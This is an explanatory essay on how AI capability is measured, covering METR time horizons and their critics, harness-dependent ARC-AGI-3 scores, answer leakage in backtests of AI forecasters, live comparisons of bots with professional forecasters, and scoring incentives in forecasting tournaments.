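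In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found a different distortion, which comes from METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. His reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems estimated this relationship from the data instead. The straight line fits fairly well for most task lengths, but the relationship is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

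Much of the early growth on METR's chart took place across this flat stretch. Lee puts the horizon at 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. That tenfold rise required less improvement than it appears to. But the flat stretch can't explain the increase from 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 six months later. The horizon doubled twice in that time, close to the 89-day rate, although Opus 4.6's wide interval makes the pace uncertain.

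### What critics object to

Some of the earliest criticism was about using human time to measure difficulty at all. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praised the care METR took over its tasks but called the graph's premise flawed. He also complained that METR's posts and tweets dropped the careful qualifications in its technical report. Fithian's results support Marcus for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, where human time is a weak predictor of difficulty for a model, but they support METR over the rest of the range.

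METR acknowledges that its horizons apply mainly to software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the horizons there differed widely in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. So a claim like "AI can now do 12-hour tasks" needs to specify the kind of task.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR replies that they are skilled professionals, most from highly ranked universities. It concedes that its times are probably too long, because the people it hired knew less about each task than someone who does that work every day. It recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new employee or freelance contractor.

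Another error makes the horizons too short. METR averages only the successful attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and gave up. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for the failures raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Whether this outweighs the lack of context depends on whom the model would replace. If the comparison is with an experienced employee, the horizons are probably too long.

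Some of METR's individual task times are plainly doubtful. A contributor to HCAST, one of METR's task sources, points out in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* that METR lists 18 hours for the easy version of the contributor's own task and 10 hours for the hard version.

Another essay, *How to game the METR plot*, focuses on tasks of one to four hours, of which the original suite had only 14. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours and on none of two to four hours. The logistic curve couldn't fit such a sudden drop, and the estimated horizon was 59 minutes, even though the model passed more than half of the tasks just above that length. The essay also warns that because METR published the topics of these tasks, a developer could raise its horizon by training on a few similar problems, perhaps unintentionally.

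The warning about gaming is plausible, but the essay doesn't show that any developer has gamed the metric. The poor fit is a defect in that model's estimate, though it seems to matter less for the trend. A LessWrong reader who estimated horizons without assuming a logistic curve got wider intervals but a similar overall pattern.

Witkin's broadest complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR itself listed most of the reasons: a program must be able to score every task, no other people or AI systems are involved, resources are rarely limited, and few tasks penalize mistakes. METR also found that models did worse on its messier tasks and scored lower when people judged the whole piece of work, as the SWE-bench maintainers did. Witkin concludes that the chart reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The evidence justifies a narrower claim, that the chart is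 a fair guide to progress on well-specified technical tasks but overstates how long a task models can manage in ordinary work.

### Measurements on real research

In late 2026, data from inside AI companies gave a rough idea of how much METR's time horizons might be overstated. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculated that models succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. His estimates on METR's scale, derived from a general index of AI capabilities, were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

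Part of that gap comes from a difference in definition. Naam notes that an expert in a task's field may finish a METR task up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmer METR has in mind. Even after a tenfold adjustment, the benchmark-based estimates would be three or four times too long.

Naam also argues that progress on real work at OpenAI is much slower than METR's trend would predict. This depends partly on the success rate one chooses. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the estimated success of its agents by task length:

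| Length of research task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting METR's kind of curve to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. At that rate, the horizon doubles about every five months, which is slower than the rate METR found since 2024 but faster than the rate it found since 2019. On the same curves, the 80% horizon hardly grew, from about 13 minutes to 16 minutes. The curve became flatter, so agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones.

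Two data points a month are too few for a firm estimate, and the 80% figures lie far outside the ranges in the table. But they show how one set of results can support both "progress is fast" and "progress is slow". Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

METR responded to the shortage of long and realistic tasks with an update in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence on the capabilities most relevant to speeding up AI research. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an MIT Technology Review report. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models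 did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR staff considered none of the AI evaluations the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These judgement tasks are closer to the work that critics said was missing, but their results depend on what METR's staff find useful, a problem that automatic scoring avoids. Newsroom America reports that the lengths of the new long tasks are estimates, so there is still a shortage of measured human times.

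### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

METR chooses a harness to suit each model, which helps it find out what the model can do but makes comparisons between models less strict. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation instead put every company's model in the same simple harness. The foundation's earlier puzzles had shown that the released o3 was weaker than the version OpenAI had demonstrated.

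ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games on a two-dimensional grid, all of which people can solve. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with a human baseline from tests on about 500 members of the public.

In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the low score to the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

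OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and used compaction, which replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, but it is easy to see why a model that loses its plans after each move would learn slowly.

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on games that it keeps semi-private. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction, as OpenAI's products do. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of each run for six settings of how much the model reasons:

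| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Approximate Standard cost | Approximate Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

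With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest reasoning setting, 34 points more than its best result on the Standard harness. Every adapter run cost less than the Standard run at the same setting. Each headline figure is the best of six results, which slightly overstates performance, but ARC Prize published all twelve results and labelled the harness.

Both scores were obtained without cheating, but neither is the model's "true" score. The Standard harness is the right one for comparing companies' models under the same conditions. ARC Prize also believes that an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person, should be able to solve the games with this harness. The Provider Adapter result is more useful to a customer who wants to know what Astra can do with the features OpenAI sells alongside it.

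Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, even though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made this mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is 55 points higher than Sol. The remaining 37 points came from the change of harness and reasoning setting.

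Using the same harness for every model isn't perfectly fair either. OpenAI trains its models to rely on their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards it may hurt them more than models trained in other ways. Other companies' models may also benefit from a better harness. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with its software, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. Strands reported this figure about its own product, and it would be even weaker evidence if it came from the public games, which anyone can study while building a harness. Still, the figure makes it risky to assume from Astra's lead over Opus 5 on the Standard harness that customers could achieve more with Astra.

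Astra's near-perfect score is also limited evidence of its ability outside the games. At its maximum setting with the adapter, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it learns these games at least as efficiently as the typical person who finished them. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

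## Testing whether language models forecast as well as people

Some of the best-known early claims about AI forecasters came from tests on questions whose answers the researchers already had, just as the makers of ARC-AGI-3 know the solutions to its games in advance. A test on questions that are still open should have no answer key to leak, because nobody knows the answers until the events happen or the deadlines pass.

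In 2024, three research groups reported that language models had approached or surpassed human forecasters. Halawi and colleagues titled their paper *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. Schoenegger and colleagues reported in Science Advances that the pooled forecasts of several models rivalled those of a human crowd. Phan and colleagues made the strongest claim in a technical report titled *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. Within the year, Bosse and colleagues published a rebuttal on LessWrong, and Halawi questioned whether the model behind Phan's system really had no information about the period it was forecasting.

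Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) published the fullest re-examination, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. They argue that nobody should rely on results like those reported for the 2024 systems until someone has ruled out the faults they found. They did not rerun those systems, and they concede that they cannot prove the faults had raised anyone's scores.

### Why developers test on the past

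The best way to test a forecaster is to ask about events that haven't happened, wait, and score the answers. This can take months or years, and by then the developer has usually moved on to another model. Most developers therefore use a backtest. They pick a past date, give the system only information from before it, and ask about events that have happened since. They can score the answers immediately and learn within hours whether a change to a prompt helped.

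A backtest is only fair if no information from after the chosen date reaches the system. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways this temporal leakage happens, the first of which doesn't involve a leaked document.

### Leaks through the choice of questions

Suppose that in 2021 someone asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, but she died in 2022, so a researcher in 2025 could use the question in a backtest. A system that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can work out that the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been confirmed yet.

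Paleka and colleagues found questions in Halawi's dataset whose answers could be inferred from their inclusion. The dataset covered questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and one asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question couldn't resolve to no until 2036, so the answer had to be yes. At least 3.8% of the questions had this fault, as did at least 10% in a later benchmark by Tao and colleagues. Perfect answers on 3.8% of typical questions would lower an average Brier score by only about 4%, so this fault alone can't explain Halawi's result.

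The problem is worse when researchers write the questions from news reports after the events. Newspapers report that schools in Nevada have closed, but seldom that schools in Washington have stayed open. One dataset, by Dai and colleagues, included a question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster would have thought this very unlikely, but anyone who knew that the questions came from news reports would have said yes.

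To test how well such clues predict the answers, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on the dataset without giving it any documents. It answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, in a set balanced so that guessing would get 50%. On questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it got only 55% and 59% right.

Generating questions from the news can also leave some out. In 2024 a forecaster might reasonably have been asked to predict a company's revenue for the third quarter of 2025. If the company shut down early in 2025 and journalists stopped writing about it, a researcher who generates questions from the news will probably not include one about its revenue.

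### Leaks through search and memory

Forecasting systems usually search the web, so a backtest has to hide everything published after the chosen date. Google and other search engines can filter results by date, but they often get the dates wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize.

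Even correctly dated pages can leak information about later events, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 gave prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, although Wuhan is a huge city and few outsiders had heard of the institute then. A forecaster who saw those results might guess that the institute was about to matter. This kind of leak is harder to prove, since nobody has the results that Google would have shown in 2018.

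Later information can also leak through the model's own memory. Developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model is supposed to have no information, to warn users that its knowledge may be out of date. They don't guarantee the date for experiments. GPT-4o's official cutoff was October 2023, and it normally answered that it didn't know when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, because newspapers had discussed a November visit in October. System prompts can also reveal later events. One for Claude reportedly stated that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025, two months after the model's cutoff.

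When a model is trained to forecast, questions about later events can reveal the answers to earlier ones. If the model learns who won an election and then practises on a question about the primaries, it already has the answer. Putting the training questions in date order prevents this, but the model then only practises predicting the near future.

### An audit of date-filtered search

The examples from search engines were hand-picked, so they couldn't show how often leaks occur. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) counted leaks for 393 resolved Metaculus questions. They had a language model write 10 to 20 searches for each question and set the date filter to the day the question opened. The searches returned about 100 pages per question. Another language model graded each page from 0 (no useful later information) to 4 (gives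 away the answer).

| Share of questions with at least one such page | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Strong clue or the answer itself | 71% | 81% |
| The answer itself | 41% | 55% |

Most of the leaks were mundane. A database of missile launches, first published in 2017, was updated with new launches until 2023. The text of a 2016 article contained no later information, but its list of related stories mentioned a North Korean missile test from December 2023. Another page gave 2020 as the date of its last update but described Finland joining NATO in 2023, so a system that checked the dates printed on pages would have let it through.

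The model's grades matched those of human annotators 76% of the time on a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the problem is clearly common. Pages for older questions contained later information more often, because they had had longer to change. The share was about 46% for questions from 2021, compared with about 27% for 2025.

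El Lahib and colleagues then measured what leaks do to a score. They had an open-weight OpenAI model forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after its knowledge cutoff:

| What the model could read | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.244 |
| Only pages without later information | 0.242 |
| Only pages with strong clues or the answer | 0.108 |

The abstract gives the last figure as 0.10. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. On average, the model did barely better than that without leaks, but it looked like a good forecaster with them.

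The drop overstates what would happen in a typical backtest, because the researchers chose 93 questions that all had leaked answers and removed all the clean pages in the leaky condition. If a system scored 0.108 on the 41% of questions where Google revealed the answer and 0.242 on the rest, its overall score would be about 0.19. That would still be a large improvement over 0.242, due entirely to leaked answers.

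Halawi's and Phan's groups both relied on date filters or pages' reported publication dates. Phan's group also tried to filter out articles that obviously contained later information. That filtering helps but can introduce bias. If an article pointed to the wrong outcome before someone updated it, removing it gives the system an advantage, because a real forecaster would have read the misleading version.

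### When a good score doesn't carry over

Even without leaks, a ranking may put the wrong forecaster first, because one event can settle many questions. Many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who won the election in November 2024. A careful forecaster in September 2024 would have averaged over both outcomes. A system that treated one candidate's victory as certain would have done either very well or very badly on those questions as a group.

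Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a series of coin flips. All the coins are biased the same way, two to one, but nobody knows in advance whether they favour heads or tails. These are the expected Brier scores of three forecasters who give the same answer for every flip:

| Probability of heads | If the coins favour heads | If the coins favour tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
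| 33% | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The honest answer, 50%, has the best average score. But over a long series it almost never comes first, because one of the gamblers will have guessed right. A prize for first place therefore rewards gambling even when a proper scoring rule rewards honesty on average, and some human contestants exploit this on purpose. A model can benefit without intending to, because when many models enter with different biases, the winner is likely to be one whose bias happened to suit that year's events. Adding questions about the same year doesn't help much, so a fair test has to cover several separate periods.

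The mix of questions also affects what a forecasting benchmark measures. Half of the 6,402 questions in an early version of ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with expert human forecasters, came from a database of armed conflicts. These all followed one of two templates, such as whether a country would have more events of some type in the next 30 days than its recent average. Doing well on them may be weak evidence of skill at predicting a coup. Questions on the prediction market Manifold can instead be too personal, such as "Will I go to the gym today?"

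Comparing models with human forecasters can also be circular. Since May 2023, people on Manifold have been betting on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explaining their reasons. A model that finds that page can match the crowd by repeating the market's probability. Paleka and colleagues suggest instead giving every system the market price and measuring how much its forecast improves on that price.

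### What the remedies cost

Leaks through the choice of questions are the easiest to fix. A researcher can keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test, though this leaves a smaller set. Preventing leaks through memory requires a gap of a few months between the model's stated training cutoff and the first question. But developers now train on data from closer to the release date and replace their models sooner, so the period left for a backtest is shrinking, and the remaining questions are fewer and more short-term.

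For search, the best remedy is to save web pages before the questions resolve and let the system read only those. FutureSearch, a forecasting start-up, has built a benchmark this way. Somebody has to guess which pages will be useful, and the system can't read any that weren't saved. FutureSearch also uses live Google results to rank its saved pages, so some hindsight remains, as the company acknowledges. A simpler search program that only matches words would avoid this, but it would find worse sources. El Lahib and colleagues recommend using saved pages but haven't tested how well they work.

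Developers can still fool themselves when they test with saved pages. A developer who tries 50 versions of a prompt on the same old questions and keeps the best is selecting partly for luck, as is a company that picks the best of many variants tested on Chatbot Arena.

Live questions avoid all these leaks, but testing on them is slow. Metaculus ran a tournament for AI systems from January to mid-April 2026, and Wilson (2026) published the analysis, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, on 2 September. A live test also yields only as many results as there are real events to forecast, and nobody can rerun it with a better prompt.

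### Professional forecasters against bots

Metaculus has the best live comparison. Its tournaments pit bots (forecasting systems built around language models) against ten professional forecasters (Pros). The Spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. The Pros answered 99 of the questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them.

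The main result compares two teams, each of which pools its members' forecasts, usually by taking the median. The bot team consists of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros didn't answer. This is a sound way to choose it, since luck on those questions doesn't carry over to the shared ones. On yes-or-no questions, the score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. A negative score means the Pros were better:

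| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The last row comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, and its interval is estimated from the p-value of 0.935.

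The first four rows are the best available check on the 2024 claims of human-level and superhuman forecasting. In the same period, a team of the ten best bots lost to the Pros on questions that could not have leaked. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did. These results rule out "superhuman" for the bots in these tournaments, but they don't refute claims based on comparisons with ordinary crowds, because the Pros are a stronger group.

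By Spring 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The change from −20 is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The remaining difference is not statistically significant. Such a result is often weak evidence of equality, but the interval here is narrow. Even at its lower end, the bots would have given the actual outcome only about 5% less probability than the Pros.

The bots did less well in the individual rankings. In Spring, nine of the ten Pros finished ahead of every bot. That ranking is by total points, which penalises bots that skip questions. One bot, Preseen-Chestnut, had a higher average than six of the Pros but answered only 71 questions. In Summer, only four Pros beat every bot.

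These results don't show that an ordinary chatbot forecasts as well as a professional, because the strongest bots run several searches and combine several models. Metaculus also enters leading models with one standard prompt and a news search, and in Spring only one of these entries reached the top 20. In Summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could pass its Pros by mid-2027, and the specialised bots have already come close.

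### ForecastBench and the market price

The most widely quoted claim of parity came from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in past forecasting tournaments. The institute, which runs ForecastBench, found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. For the best system, from the company Cassi AI, a test of the hypothesis of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. On questions taken from prediction markets, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

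The human data in the comparison are limited and old. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis with published code, 39 superforecasters made one set of forecasts on 21 July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved, along with 521 questions generated from databases. The AI systems answered different questions in later rounds, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. For each market question, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. After that adjustment, Cassi's system was ahead of the superforecasters by about 0.005, with widely overlapping intervals.

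Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the humans worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The Forecasting Research Institute had itself warned that its extrapolation from 2024 grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also pointed out that Metaculus's Pros had won "by a large margin", which was true of the seasons published by then, six weeks before the Spring results came out.

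A bigger difficulty is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price. Dominus worked out how a system would score by simply repeating it, on an index where always answering 50% gets 50 and perfect foresight gets 100:

| Forecaster, on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Repeating the price | 70.9 |
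| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The baseline models were close to useless on these questions when they weren't given the market price. Even when they were given it, they would have done better by copying it. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

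The superforecasters also had the market price, and at least one wrote that it seemed about right. The comparison is fair in that respect, but it measures how much each side can add to the information in that price, and both seem to add a little. That is a weaker result than an AI matching superforecasters on questions that no market has priced, where a government or company would most need help.

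Good Judgment cites a Financial Times backtest on US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. The system's explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to the public, for the first time. AIs also came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in under 150 hours, and it beat entries from four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

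Hindustan Times mentions hundreds of entrants but gives neither the number of questions nor the winning margin, so it is hard to tell how much luck contributed. The field is also weaker than its size suggests. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the Spring 2026 Cup, in the top 3%. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 contestants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, which put it in the lower half of that group. A bot that comes first has also beaten these regular contestants, but there may be only about fifty of them, and they are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

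Three AIs finishing in the top five is better evidence than the win, because it would take more than one lucky guess. It also fits the Metaculus tournaments, where bots and Pros scored nearly the same. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI company Preseen, still compares such results to "exhibition results" rather than strict head-to-head contests.

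Some developers point to their betting profits. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market, and that FutureSearch was up 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio there. Profits show that a bettor has done better than copying the market price, which is hard to show with ForecastBench. But people whose bots lose money rarely publicize their results, and turning $35 into that much requires enormous risks. FutureSearch's smaller gain would be more informative if it continued for several years.

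### Conditional and long-range questions

The live results resolve the concern about temporal leakage for the bots that took part, but they don't show that the same skill extends to other kinds of question. Decision-makers often want a conditional forecast, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. Around late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The experts quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) thought AI had improved since then but was still behind the top superforecasters, and the institute was preparing a new test.

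Long-range forecasts are harder to check. The Cup's questions resolve within about four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* noted that ForecastBench's resolved questions lean towards the shortest horizons. A forecaster at Mantic, another AI start-up, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, although nobody has been able to test this rigorously. A live test of five-year forecasts takes five years, and a backtest over the same period would need a model with no knowledge of those years. Such models are too old to be of much interest.

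## Incentives in forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

A live tournament keeps the answers from leaking, but forecasters who want a prize or a trading profit may still do better by exaggerating or by changing the outcome than by forecasting accurately.

### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The Brier score is proper, so forecasters who care only about their expected score can't gain by misreporting. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $q$ and reports $p$. The squared error will be $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't, so the expected score is

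$$\begin{aligned}E[B]&=q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2\\&=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)\end{aligned}$$

The forecaster controls only $(p-q)^2$, which is zero when the report is honest. The other term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely but reports 100% therefore expects a Brier score of 0.20 instead of 0.16.

This works if organisers pay every forecaster according to their score. They rarely do so outside the laboratory, according to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021). Most organisers rank the entrants and reward only the top few, because one big prize attracts more attention and is simpler to pay out. Netflix, for example, offered $1 million to the team that best predicted its users' film ratings.

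### What a prize for first place does

Suppose everyone in a tournament honestly reports 80% on five independent questions, except one entrant who reports 100% on all of them. That entrant has the worst expected score. But there is about a 33% chance (0.8 to the fifth power) that all five events happen, in which case the exaggerator gets a perfect score and comes first. If any of the events doesn't happen, the exaggerator comes last. In a field of 100, each honest entrant has less than a 1% chance of winning the prize.

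More questions make this gamble less attractive. The exaggerator wins only if fewer than one in ten events fail to happen. With 40 questions and eight expected failures, the exaggerator needs three or fewer, which has about a 3% chance of happening.

That is still better than splitting the prize equally among 100 people, and a smaller exaggeration can also work. If everyone else reports 80% on every question, an entrant who reports 81% on one question and 80% on the rest wins 80% of the time, however many questions there are. Real forecasters disagree, so beating them takes a bigger risk. Adding questions weakens the incentive to exaggerate but doesn't remove it.

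In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) measured the incentive to distort forecasts in a more realistic field. They simulated a forecaster who knew the true odds on five numerical questions and faced 30 less accurate rivals. When honest, this forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time, not far above the 9.7% expected from luck alone. Distorting one forecast raised the figure to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. These two figures are probably slightly too high because they are the best results from many distortions tried. With about ten questions, distorting one forecast helped much less.

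They also simulated a tournament with ten yes-or-no questions and four kinds of entrant. The most successful were skilled forecasters who took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it at random to 0% or 100%. Honest skilled forecasters did worst, behind even the unskilled ones, some of whom got lucky.

At least one winner has used this kind of strategy in a real competition. Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, runs a yearly competition to predict the results of a US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his rivals' likely entries. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the prize-winning top five. This broke no rule, but it meant the organisers received forecasts chosen to win a prize rather than to be as accurate as possible.

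### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest can give every forecaster a strict incentive to be honest if it picks a single winner without any element of chance. They propose a lottery called ELF, short for Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism. Each of the $n$ entrants starts with an equal chance, which rises or falls depending on how their score compares with the average of the others. For one question, entrant $i$ wins with probability

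$$f_i=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n}\left(R_i-\bar{R}_{\text{others}}\right)$$

where $R$ is one minus the squared error, so higher is better. These probabilities always add up to one. Since entrants can't change the others' scores, they can only improve their chances by improving their own expected score, which requires honesty. With several questions, ELF averages these probabilities.

In the five-question example with ten entrants, the exaggerator's chance of winning under ELF would be 9.6%, compared with 10% for an honest report. ELF removes the incentive to exaggerate, but skill improves an entrant's chances very little. No entrant's chance can exceed $2/n$, so in a field of 100 even a perfect forecaster with very poor rivals would win at most 2% of the time. For two forecasters and one question, Witkowski and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, no other contest in which honest reporting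 is the best strategy picks the better forecaster more often.

Their other design, I-ELF, holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, the best forecaster is almost certain to win. But if two forecasters' average Brier scores differ by 0.05, the better one needs roughly 1,100 questions to have a 95% chance of winning, nearly four times as many as Metaculus scored in its Spring 2026 tournament. I-ELF also guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe the questions' outcomes are independent, which would not be true of many questions that depend on the same election.

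Exaggerated forecasts may not always hurt the organiser. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts was more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. They reply that better methods of combining forecasts outperform simple averaging in practice and can use honest forecasts.

### An improper rule in use

Some tournaments have used rules that reward dishonest forecasts even when there is no prize. In 2021, Sempere and Lawsen showed this for Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and for CSET-Foretell, which ran on the same software.

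Those sites averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time a question was open. If a question planned for a year resolved after two weeks, those two weeks determined the whole score, but if it ran for the full year, they counted for only 2/52 of it.

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and otherwise won't happen at all. A forecaster who reports $p$ for the first two weeks and 0% afterwards has an expected score of

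$$0.1(1-p)^2+0.9\cdot\frac{2}{52}\,p^2$$

This is lowest when the forecaster reports about 74%, despite believing 10%. Sempere and Lawsen also claim that someone who sees a 1% chance of an event on the first day of a two-year question should report 99.86%. Their own formula gives about 88%, so the figure is a mistake, but the distortion is still huge. They point out that a question about nuclear war, posted at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, could have had this flaw.

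Sempere and Lawsen's evidence that the rule affected real forecasts is thin because it comes from one question. The crowd's probability that Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021 started very high and then fell, roughly as the faulty rule would encourage. Sempere and Lawsen don't think the forecasters were exaggerating on purpose, since people may simply learn to do whatever earns them points.

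The remedy is to weight each day by the question's full planned length, even if the question resolves early. Metaculus already did this in 2021. Questions that resolve early are then worth fewer points, which confused so many new users that Metaculus added an explanation to its help page.

Good Judgment, the company behind Good Judgment Open, told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It said it had raised the problem during the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament in the 2010s, where superforecasters first became known, but the other participants had voted against fixing it. It added that its superforecasters work on a private platform with a proper scoring rule.

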